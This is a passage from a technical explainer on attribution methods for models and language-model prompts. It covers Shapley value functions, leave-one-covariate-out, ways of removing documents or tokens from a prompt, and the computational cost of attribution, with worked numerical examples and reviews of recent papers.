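"True to the data" also needs a qualification, because the conditional expectation averages the model's outputs and so includes the model's mistakes. The scores describe the data alone only if the model's probabilities are the true ones. Frye and colleagues show that the conditional value of a subset is then p(y | x_S), the true probability of the outcome given the values we keep.

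The three value functions therefore measure different things. A fixed baseline shows why the output differs from the output for one reference case. Marginal replacement shows how the output responds when we set an input and leave the others unchanged. Conditional replacement shows how much the expected output changes when we learn an input's value. Marginal replacement is usually more relevant for a developer who wants to know what made a model produce an answer, as long as the model's behaviour on the spliced inputs is meaningful.

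### Adding causal knowledge

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, rejects the compromise and argues that conditional scores are unsound whenever inputs are correlated. For a linear model f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional Shapley value of the first input is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2) × (β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model ignores the first input, β₁ is 0 but that input's score is ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld explains this with two possible worlds. In one, the first input causes the second, so we credit the first input before the second. In the other, the causation and the order of credit are reversed. The conditional Shapley value is the average of the scores in the two worlds.

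In the example with q = 0.9, x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0 if x₁ comes first. If x₂ comes first, x₁ scores 0.1 and x₂ scores 0.4. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂, as before. Rozenfeld concludes that conditioning treats a correlation as causation in both directions.

The arithmetic is correct, but any Shapley value for two inputs averages over their two orders, so the averaging alone is not a causal claim. A person can learn something about x₁ from x₂ without believing that either causes the other. The argument is a good reason not to interpret conditional scores as effects, but it doesn't refute their use as measures of information unless we also accept Rozenfeld's premise that explanation is always about causes. Rozenfeld grants that marginal replacement can produce impossible inputs, but regards this as a practical problem that better data or models could reduce.

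If the causal relations among the inputs are known, the value function can include them. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) replaces conditioning with an intervention in the world, so that setting one input also changes whatever that input causes. The scores equal the marginal ones when a common cause explains the correlation between two inputs, because setting one does not change the other, and they equal the conditional ones when each input influences the other.

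In the two-input example, x₂ would get credit only if it causally influences x₁. If x₁ is a person's blood pressure and x₂ records whether that person eats a lot of salt, the score of 0.2 for x₂ would represent an indirect effect on the output. If x₂ is instead a second reading of the same blood pressure, its score would be 0. This distinction is sensible, but an analyst can't make it from the data, and using the wrong causal diagram would give the wrong scores.

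*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) takes the data into account differently, by multiplying the model's output by the probability of the input, so impossible combinations contribute nothing. An input scores zero if neither the model nor the probability depends on it. With the baseline (0, 0) and q = 0.9, x₁ scores 0.25 and x₂ scores 0.2. The ignored input, x₂, still gets credit, this time because it changes the combination's probability. The scores also no longer add up to a difference in the model's output.

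### Estimating the conditional distribution

Marginal replacement needs only a sample of past examples, whereas conditional replacement needs an estimate of how the missing inputs depend on the ones we keep. This dependence differs for each subset of inputs. The two main approaches to conditional replacement are generating plausible replacements and predicting the average output directly.

The simplest generators assume that the data follow a particular distribution. If all the inputs are jointly normal, standard formulas give the distribution of the missing ones from the means and correlations. Aas and colleagues found that this worked best when the assumption was true but did worse than other methods when the data formed two separate clusters. Their alternative weights each past example by how closely it matches the values we keep. It assumes no particular distribution, but close matches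 become rare as we keep more values, so they recommend it only for subsets of up to about three inputs. The analyst must also choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. If they hardly fall at all, every example counts almost equally and the result is close to the marginal expectation.

A neural network can also learn to generate the missing values. Frye and colleagues compared such a generator with a second network that predicts the explained model's output from whichever inputs remain. The second network was more accurate on all four of their datasets and needed about a tenth as many runs of the explained model. But it works only for the model it was trained to predict, while a generator can be reused for any model that uses the same data.

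Direct prediction works because the conditional expectation is the prediction that minimises the average squared error. Any regression that predicts f(x) from the values we keep is therefore an estimate of v(S). *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses the same property to compare methods on real data, where the true Shapley values are unknown. It measures the average squared difference between the model's output and the estimated v(S). This error can't reach zero because part of the input is missing.

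| Dataset | Inputs | Average correlation | Error with marginal replacement | Lowest error of any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical inputs only | 7 | 0.89 | 8.68 | 1.14 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.071 |

The marginal expectation approximates the conditional one poorly on the abalone data, where the inputs are different measurements of the same shellfish. These errors are not evidence for either definition, because the conditional expectation minimises this error measure by construction.

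The most accurate methods usually fit a separate regression for every subset, which can be slow. Olsen and Christensen avoided this by using TabPFN, a model trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables that can make predictions for a new table without further training. On the version of the abalone data with a non-numerical input, TabPFN reduced the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes and the error by 3.3%, although it ran on a graphics processor and the older method did not. On the wine data, where the model being explained was a random forest, TabPFN's lowest error was 0.129, while a random forest fitted to each subset reached 0.071. This result agrees with the advice in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) to use a regression that resembles the model being explained.

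A census dataset with 14 inputs has 16,384 subsets of inputs. The faster method, TabPFN, still took up to three days to explain 162 predictions, and the slower alternative took 35 days.

### Refitting the model without an input

Another way to deal with a missing input is to train a new model that never had it. *Leave-one-covariate-out* does this for one input at a time (statisticians call the inputs of a model covariates):

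LOCO(j) = average error of a model trained without input j − average error of the full model.

Retraining the model without each input needs no replacement values and takes one extra training run per input. Because this method averages over many examples, it measures how useful an input is in general and doesn't explain any single prediction.

LOCO is nevertheless close to conditional replacement. If the full model and the smaller model without input j are both the best possible under squared error, the smaller model predicts the average of the full model's outputs over the examples that share the remaining inputs. This average is the conditional value of all the inputs except j, so LOCO(j) is the average, over all examples, of the squared conditional leave-one-out score. If we instead measure error by the negative log-probability of the outcome, LOCO(j) becomes the conditional mutual information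 between input j and the outcome, given the other inputs.

Suppose the outcome in the two-input example is x₁. Without x₁, the best model predicts the outcome from x₂ and has an average squared error of q(1 − q), or 0.09 at q = 0.9. The full model has no error, so x₁ has a LOCO of 0.09 and x₂ has a LOCO of 0.

We can also calculate Shapley values from refitted models, by letting v(S) be the reduction in squared error from using the inputs in S. The outcome's variance is 0.25, and x₁ alone reduces the error by that full amount. At q = 0.9, x₂ alone reduces it by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and the two together reduce it by 0.25. The Shapley values are therefore 0.17 for x₁ and 0.08 for x₂. The LOCO value of x₂ is 0, which is correct in the sense that we can do without x₂, but the LOCO value of x₁ is only 0.09, even though x₁ alone reduces the error by 0.25. The Shapley values add up to the full 0.25,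 but almost a third of that goes to x₂, which adds nothing when the model already has x₁.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus random noise, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, each input's LOCO is 1 − ρ² and its Shapley value is 1 + ρ. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, LOCO falls from 1 to 0 and the Shapley value rises from 1 to 2.

| Correlation | LOCO of each input | Shapley value of each input | Variance the two inputs explain together |
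|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The outcome depends on each input in the same way in every row. As the correlation rises, each input becomes easier to replace with the other, so LOCO falls. The inputs also explain more variance together, because they tend to be high or low at the same time, and the Shapley values divide that larger total. LOCO is more useful for deciding whether to stop collecting one measurement. As with leave-one-out scores, a low LOCO for both inputs doesn't mean both can be dropped.

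Frye and colleagues checked the link between refitting and conditional replacement on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten inputs and calculated Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. These values closely matched the original forest's conditional Shapley values, averaged over the data, and differed from its marginal ones. Conditional replacement thus ranked the inputs in nearly the same order as refitting, without the 1,024 training runs.

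## Removing text from a prompt

Although a language model can run with a document missing, a program still has to decide what the model receives instead. To remove A, the encyclopedia entry, from the bridge prompt, it has five main options:

| Method | What the model receives | What the score compares A with |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | B to E, moved up to close the gap | A prompt that never contained A |
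| Placeholder | A marker or neutral text where A stood | A visible blank, or the chosen neutral text |
| Blocked attention | B to E in their old positions, with A unreadable | A prompt without A but with a gap in the positions |
| Infilling | Text that a second model predicts for the gap | A likely text for that place |
| Resampling | Text that the same model writes from that point on | What the model would otherwise have written |

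Resampling applies mainly to text that the model wrote, such as its reasoning.

### Deletion and placeholders

Deletion works well for whole documents. A prompt with four search results is as ordinary as one with five, and the score shows what would have happened if the search had not returned document A. Deleting words inside a sentence is riskier because the remaining words may make no sense. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) gives two more reasons to avoid deleting tokens. Later tokens move to new positions, and the text has to be split into tokens again.

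A placeholder keeps the surrounding text in position, but the placeholder itself can affect the model's output. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces single words with a mask token, a special token that marks a missing word. The paper claims that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts, which are effects caused by input unlike the model's training data.

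Most language models probably don't treat a mask as missing information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that a diffusion language model learns by predicting masked tokens, so it learns to treat a mask as "no information at this position". A model that generates one token at a time has no token with that learned meaning.

Ordinary words can also serve as placeholders. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) used a financial sentiment classifier to score a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter. The neutral version dropped "strong" and replaced "earnings" with "financial statement". The sentiment score was 0.94 for the original and −0.04 for the neutral version, and the Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong" and 0.05 for "earnings". The low value for "earnings" means only that replacing it with "financial statement" has little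 effect on the score. The value would probably be much higher if the replacement were "losses".

### Blocking attention

Most current language models move information between positions through *attention*. At each layer, every position takes a weighted average of the information at its own position and earlier ones. To remove a document, a program can stop every other position from reading it. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, write the output of one attention unit at position t as

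o(t) = [Σⱼ M(t, j) χ(j) exp(a(t, j)) u(j)] / [Σⱼ M(t, j) χ(j) exp(a(t, j))].

Both sums run over all positions j. The vector u(j) is the information at position j, and a(t, j) measures how well position j matches the query at position t. M(t, j) is 0 if j comes after t, because the model can't use later positions when it processes t, and 1 otherwise. The survival weight χ(j) is 1 for a token we keep and 0 for a token we remove. Values between 0 and 1 partially remove a token, and the paper's sketching algorithm uses them to make fewer model calls.

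Setting χ(j) to 0 removes token j from both sums. Suppose three tokens have exp(a) values of 1, 2 and 1, so their weights are 25%, 50% and 25%. If we remove the middle token, the other two get 50% each, as they would if it had never been there. If we instead set its weight to zero after the division, the other two stay at 25% each, and the weights add up to only 50%.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. After the first layer, each remaining position therefore holds the same values as if the program had deleted the token and kept the other positions fixed. The same reasoning applies at every later layer, so the final probabilities match too.

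Blocking attention to A removes its influence only if the program does so throughout, including while the model processes the rest of the prompt. If the program blocks attention to A only from the response, the response can still attend to positions in B that contain information from A. Because the remaining text keeps its original positions, blocking also leaves a gap. The gap probably matters little for one sentence, but blocking most of a long prompt can leave related passages thousands of positions apart with nothing between them.

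Liaw and colleagues tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 12 short passages and a question about the colour of a heated coating. Removing the passage that contained the answer lowered the log-probability of the fixed response more than removing any other. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and it is an easy case because only one passage was relevant.

### How broken text distorts scores

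Models can be confident in their predictions even when the input is nonsense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One reading-comprehension model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. On average, the questions in that dataset shrank to 2.3 words. People scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 32 on the shortened ones.

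Another question was where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised. Without the word "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question was about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues argue that a low leave-one-out score for "Broncos" correctly reveals a flaw in the model. They are right, because the model didn't need the word. Shapley values are more exposed to the problem, since they give as much total weight to nearly empty inputs as to nearly complete ones.

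Broken text can also make a word look too important. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered a classifier's confidence that the review was positive from 0.979 to 0.890. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use this example to argue for filling the gap with likely words. Their method averages the classifier's outputs over the candidate words, weighted by the probabilities from BERT, a model trained to predict missing words. This average is a conditional expectation for a single word. Across 500 explanations, words that annotators had marked as neutral had an average score of 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with padding.

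Kim and colleagues also found that replacing the highest-scoring words lowered the classifier's confidence faster when the scores came from their method. That result is less persuasive because their method used BERT to compute the scores and the test also drew its replacements from BERT, which favours their method.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways to remove tokens from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they blocked attention or inserted a mask token. In the cases they highlight, deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the best method, and replacing tokens with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse. Filling the gaps with likely words was regularly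 more than 10 points worse.

They interpret lower accuracy as a sign that the input is unfamiliar to the model. But infilling can also lower accuracy by replacing most of a sentence's words and changing its meaning, so that a classifier that reads the new sentence correctly gives a different label. The mask token is unlikely to work as well for models that write text, because BERT and RoBERTa were trained on masked text and most text-writing models were not.

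When a model's confidence falls after text is removed, the removal caused the fall, since nothing else changed. Hase and colleagues accept this, but they are concerned that a model's output on unfamiliar text depends on accidents such as the random seed used in training, which people don't expect an explanation to measure. They propose training the model on incomplete inputs as well. This raised accuracy on such inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods, though it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.7 points on average. However, anyone who retrains an existing language model this way in order to explain it will be explaining a different model.

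### Tests on newer models

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how unusual altered film reviews were for Gemma-2b, a model that predicts the next token. They counted a text as out of distribution if its negative log-likelihood was above the 99th percentile for the original reviews. The ranges in the table cover three attribution methods used to choose which tokens to remove.

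| Removal method | Out of distribution, general instruction-tuned model | Out of distribution, model fine-tuned on the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the tokens | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Unknown-word token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Zeroed attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Fluent edits by another model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

For the general model, a mask token almost always put the text out of distribution by this measure, which contradicts the claim that masks avoid the problem. But the measure doesn't show how wrong the resulting scores are. A mask token is itself improbable text, and removing words also makes the following words harder to predict.

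The model that wrote the fluent edits received the opposite label, such as "negative" for a positive review, and filled the gaps to match it. A score based on these edits compares the original words with words chosen to support another answer, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the original words.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the removal method changes how an explanation is rated, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and removed the rest, either by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from unrelated examples. They then compared how well the kept tokens preserved the prediction with how well 50 random selections of the same size did. The *win rate* is how often the kept tokens preserved it better than the random ones.

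On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, ranking tokens by Llama 3.2's attention weights had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. Ranking them by gradients had a win rate of about 83% to 84% with both deletion and replacement. Attention therefore did slightly better than gradients with deletion but much worse with replacement.

Such a large gap was unusual. Changing the removal method moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold for a positive verdict in five of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate.

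Replacement produces broken text, as deletion does, so Basu and Chakraborty are too generous in presenting it as an in-distribution alternative. Their own example reads "gorgeous a seductive an". If the two methods disagree about an input's influence, the disagreement shows that the result is uncertain but not which method is right. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly advises comparing attribution methods only under identical perturbations.

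All of these experiments removed scattered words or tokens, sometimes most of the text. They are good evidence against relying on one removal method for word-level scores, but weaker evidence against deleting one whole document from a prompt that contains several.

### When infilling restores the fact

Fluent replacements avoid broken text, but they can restore the removed fact. If a program blanks out the year in A and uses a model to fill the gap, the model can copy 1932 from B or reproduce it from training. A then contains the original year again, so the response remains just as probable and A looks unimportant.

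Infilling can greatly reduce the measured influence of A even when it restores the fact only some of the time. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.9 when A gives the right year and 0.1 when it gives any other. If 80% of the replacements restore the right year, the average probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Replacing A then lowers the log-probability by only about 0.2, compared with 2.2 if every replacement gave a wrong year.

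Such a score measures what A adds to the rest of the prompt, not whether the model relied on the year. Rejecting replacements that restate the fact would not solve this, because A would then contradict B. The same contradiction occurs when a program substitutes a false year in A alone.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

If the model wrote the text being removed, it can also generate the replacement. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for the sentences that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. They chose 10 difficult mathematics problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

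To measure a sentence's importance, they cut the solution just before it and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They did the same with the sentence kept, then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed. Many continuations begin by restating the removed sentence, the same problem as with restored facts. They therefore counted only continuations whose first sentence had a similarity in meaning to the removed sentence below the median for all pairs of sentences in their data.

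Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those where the model backtracked, mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations mattered most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Both results make sense, because a model that has to answer immediately needs the calculation, while one that can continue will often redo it because its plan calls for it.

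The findings come mainly from one model and from problems chosen because the outcome was uncertain, so a single sentence may matter less on problems that a model nearly always solves. The filter also leaves few of the 100 continuations for the comparison when the model almost always writes the same thing at a given point.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these correlations substantial, partly because resampling includes indirect effects through rewritten text, while blocking attention measures direct ones. That is a fair explanation for some of the difference, but a correlation of 0.20 is too low to treat either method as a substitute for the other.

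Resampling is less suitable for retrieved documents, because a page that a language model writes about the Harlow Bridge might not resemble anything a search would return.

### What the model already knows

None of these methods removes what the model learned in training. To control what the model had learned, Trinh and colleagues built a dataset of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages. Three passages came from a collection they later used for fine-tuning, and three from a collection they held back. They compared scores before and after fine-tuning for Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3.

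Across the three models and four attribution methods, the overlap between the original ranking and the ranking after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56. The overlap measure gives most of its weight to the top ranks, and two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33. The rankings after fine-tuning were therefore only slightly to moderately closer to the original ones than random orderings would be.

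The passages also seem to overlap, so small changes unrelated to memory could easily alter their ranking. For Qwen3 32B before fine-tuning, the passage that ContextCite ranked first provided 57% of the context's benefit to accuracy when used alone, but removing it from the full context lost only 7%. Repeating the comparison after fine-tuning on unrelated text would help separate the effect of memory from that of other changes.

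The scores are more specific evidence. They shifted down for the three methods that use the log-probability of the response, as we would expect if the model needed the passages less. They changed little for TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal states instead.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify the passages the model had learned. They used questions that the model could answer without any passages after fine-tuning but not before, and treated a small effect from removing a passage as a sign that the model had learned it. The best method labelled 52% of passages correctly, where guessing would give 50%. This is unsurprising, because a passage can also score low when another passage contains the same information.

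A simpler check is to score the response with no documents in the prompt. If the response still has a high probability, the model can probably produce the answer without them, so low scores for the documents don't mean that they fail to support it. The check takes one extra model call, but it doesn't show which documents contain the facts that the model can produce on its own.

### What the response already states

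The response can also contain a copy of a fact, just as the earlier question about a salary contained the actor's name. Suppose the model answers that the bridge opened in 1932 and then adds that it turned 50 in 1982. Removing every document that gives the opening year has little effect on the score of the second statement, because the year is still available to the model in the first statement.

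One response is to treat the generated text as a source too. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, score a reasoning model's written thoughts alongside the documents and remove them by blocking attention in every layer. This can show that the final answer depends on a particular thought, but not which document led to that thought.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence back through the generated text. Its method, CAGE, first uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence in the prompt or response. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. It then multiplies the influences along each path from the prompt to the sentence being explained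 and adds the products.

Suppose the prompt contains A but not B. The first statement gets 0.8 of its influence from A and 0.2 from the question, while the second gets 0.9 from the first statement and 0.1 from the question. A's influence on the second statement is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the question's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt would assign A zero influence on the second statement.

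If W is the table of direct influences, the total influence is

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. W contains paths of one step, W² paths of two steps, and so on. The sum ends after finitely many terms because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on mathematical word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured coverage, the share of relevant sentences whose credit was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. When the underlying method replaced sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, coverage rose from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44. Replacing sentences with text from another model gave similar figures, so tracing influence through the response mattered much more here than the choice of replacement.

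Coverage is a lenient measure, however. In their printed example, relevant and irrelevant sentences alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same score would achieve full coverage. Their other tests, which removed prompt sentences in order of score and recorded how quickly the probability of the output fell, are more convincing. CAGE did better in all 80 main comparisons, with average improvements of 16% on the mathematical problems and 11% on two other datasets.

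CAGE cannot attribute any part of a response to the model's own knowledge, because the influences on each generated sentence must add up to 1. If the model recalled the opening year from training, CAGE would still divide all the credit among the prompt and the earlier parts of the response. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any document that made the response less likely. Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative scores made the results worse, because positive and negative influences can cancel out along a path.

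## How many model calls each method needs

The number of model calls depends on how many subsets of the sources a method has to test.

| Method | Calls for n sources | 10 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 11 | 21 | 101 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 10³⁰ |
| Permutation sampling, m orders | m(n − 1) + 2 | 902 for m = 100 | 1,902 for m = 100 | 9,902 for m = 100 |
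| Regression on random ablations | a chosen budget | often 32 to 256 | often 32 to 256 | often 32 to 256 |

With ten sources, computing exact Shapley values takes about as many model calls as sampling 100 orders, so there is little reason to approximate. With twenty, the exact calculation takes about 550 times as many calls as sampling.

Storing results also reduces the number of calls when there are few sources, because different orders often pass through the same subset and the program only has to compute its value once. With ten sources, this cuts the calls for 100 orders from 902 to about 480 on average. With twenty sources, it only cuts them from 1,902 to about 1,690, because there are so many more subsets that repeats are rare.

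Scoring each statement of the response separately takes no extra calls, since the program can keep the log-probability of every token from every run.

Calls also differ in how much computation they take. Liu and colleagues use the common estimate that a model with P parameters needs about 2PT operations to process T tokens. If each of n sources has T tokens, leave-one-out runs the model n times on n − 1 sources, which takes 2PT × n(n − 1) operations. Doubling the number of sources therefore doubles the number of calls but roughly quadruples the computation. For 100 sentences, the model processes 9,900 sentences in total under leave-one-out, compared with about 1,600 for a regression on 32 ablations that each keep about half of the 100.

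### Faster leave-one-out scores

Liu and colleagues' system, AttriBoT, reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores in three ways. The first is *caching*. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model can reuse its results for everything before a deleted source. In the bridge example, deleting A means the model has to process B, C, D and E again, but deleting E leaves only the response to process. Across the five deletions, caching reduces the number of documents the model processes from 20 to 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10.

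Caching halves the computation in theory, but Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6 times. Their formula counts only the sources, while the model also has to process the response again after every deletion, which may explain part of the difference. Caching doesn't change the scores, apart from small rounding errors.

The second technique is *grouping*. The program first deletes each paragraph in turn, then joins the highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter prompt and deletes their sentences one at a time. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, and the program keeps two paragraphs. The model reads 90 sentences in each of the first ten deletions and 19 in each of the next twenty. The total is 1,280 sentences, compared with 9,900 for deleting each sentence in turn from the full document, which is a speedup of 7.7 times. Grouping relies on the finding that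 a paragraph's score correlates at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

The third is to use a smaller *proxy model* from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the small one measures how much each deletion lowers the probability of that response. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Since computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, these proxies should need about 9 and 70 times less computation.

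A high correlation across many sentences can still hide errors on particular ones. For example, the small model may depend on a document for a fact that the large model learned in training. It is safer to use the proxy only to discard the lowest-scoring sources, then score the rest with the large model. The ten sources that the 8-billion-parameter proxy scored highest included 85% of those with unusually high scores under the large model.

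Combining the techniques made attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. Scoring all the sources then takes about a thirtieth of the time the large model takes to write the response. Liu and colleagues tested accuracy by checking whether the approximate scores ranked first the sources that scored unusually high under the large model. For any given amount of computation, some version of AttriBoT did at least as well as the alternatives, and it matched ContextCite with a small fraction of the computation.

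The comparison with ContextCite is of limited use because it measures agreement with leave-one-out scores, which ContextCite does not try to reproduce. Any credit ContextCite gives to duplicated sentences therefore counts as an error. Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with human annotations of the evidence in HotpotQA, where a 300-fold speedup lowered average precision by only 10%.

### How pruning changes the scores of copies

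Grouping and proxy pruning both calculate the final scores on a shortened prompt. A leave-one-out score depends on which other sources are present, so discarding a duplicate source changes the scores of the sources that remain.

In the full bridge prompt, C scores 4 and the other four documents score 0. If a program keeps the top two, it keeps C and has to choose the second document arbitrarily.

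| Documents kept | Value of the shortened prompt | Scores in the shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 10 | A 6, C 4 |
| C and D | 4 | C 4, D 0 |
| C and E | 6 | C 4, E 2 |

If the program happens to keep A, then A's score rises from 0 to 6, above C's. If it keeps D, no document gets any credit for the opening year. Neither set of scores approximates leave-one-out in the original prompt well, though the scores of A and C are arguably more useful than the original ones.

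With grouping, the result depends on whether the copies, A and B, are in the same group. If they are, deleting that group lowers the value by 4, so the group ties with C and the program probably keeps it. The final scores of A and B are then zero, as they should be. If A and B are in different groups, both groups score zero and the program may discard both.

One extra call, on the shortened prompt, can detect the more serious error. If the shortened prompt has the same value as the full one, as it does when A and C are kept, pruning has lost no support for the response. A fall from 10 to 4 means the program has discarded something the response needs. To get true leave-one-out scores for the surviving sources, the program can delete each one from the full prompt instead of the shortened one. In the example with 100 sentences, this raises the total from 1,280 sentences read to 2,880, but deleting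 every sentence in turn would still require reading 3.4 times as many.

### Estimating all the deletions from derivatives

In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues showed that the number of calls for approximate leave-one-out scores need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm uses the partial removal described earlier, in which a weight between 0 and 1 determines how much attention other positions can pay to a token. This makes v a smooth function of the weights, so calculus can predict what happens when a token disappears completely:

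v(N without i) = v(N) + c₁(i) + c₂(i) + c₃(i) + …

This is a Taylor series. The term c₁(i) is the rate at which v changes when we begin to remove token i. The later terms account for changes in this rate as we remove more of the token. For example, if v is 10 − 4w² when we remove a fraction w of a token, the initial rate is zero even though full removal lowers v by 4.

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, computes c₁ for every token at once, giving a list of rates called the *gradient*. The higher terms are harder to compute because the second-order coefficients form an n × n table and the third-order coefficients form a table with n³ entries. Leave-one-out scores need only the diagonal of each table, which describes the effect of changing one token alone.

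Liaw and colleagues estimate the diagonals by differentiating the gradient along random directions. Suppose two tokens have the second-order table

M = [3 1; 1 2],

whose diagonal entries are 3 and 2. Choose a random sign for each token and call the pair g. Half of the gradient's rate of change in the direction g equals M times g, so nobody has to write out M. Multiplying each entry of the result by its own sign then gives an estimate of the diagonal.

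| Direction g | M times g | After multiplying by the signs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Average | | (3, 2) |

The off-diagonal entries cancel on average, and each direction gives an estimate for every token. The actual algorithm uses random complex numbers instead of signs because they also work for the higher-order tables. It then deletes the tokens with the least certain estimates, one at a time, to get their exact values.

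The guarantee requires the coefficients to shrink quickly, a condition that Liaw and colleagues call *stability*. Let ‖T_r‖ be the square root of the sum of the squares of all the coefficients of order r. The condition is

‖T_r‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

where α(B) should not grow with the length of the prompt. The proof uses B = 4, so the bound becomes four times smaller with each order. Stopping after N orders then leaves an error of at most α(4) / (3 × 4ᴺ).

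If the condition holds, the algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values to within ε × α(4), with a fixed probability of success such as 99%, using a number of calls of the order of

√log(1/ε) / ε.

Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many calls, regardless of the prompt's length. An earlier technique that differentiates v instead of its gradient would need on the order of log(n)/ε² calls.

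Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that uses only the model's values, gradients and derivatives of gradients can always achieve this accuracy with fewer calls, up to a constant factor. The proof uses quadratic functions, for which the task amounts to estimating the diagonal of a random matrix from its products with chosen vectors. This lower bound doesn't rule out a faster algorithm that uses the structure of a particular model.

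With the constants in the proof, the algorithm needs about 19,500 calls for ε = 1/16 and a 99% chance of success, so deleting tokens one at a time takes fewer calls for any prompt shorter than about 19,500 tokens. Each call also takes more computation than an ordinary one, because it computes a gradient and several higher derivatives. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so the algorithm may need far fewer calls in practice, but only experiments can show how many.

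The only experiment so far is the proof of concept with 12 passages and a question about a heated coating. Liaw and colleagues used the gradient to pick out the passage that contained the answer and calculated its score exactly. They then estimated the other 11 scores from eight random directions, repeating the estimate 128 times. The estimates varied less than those from the earlier technique, and the estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders.

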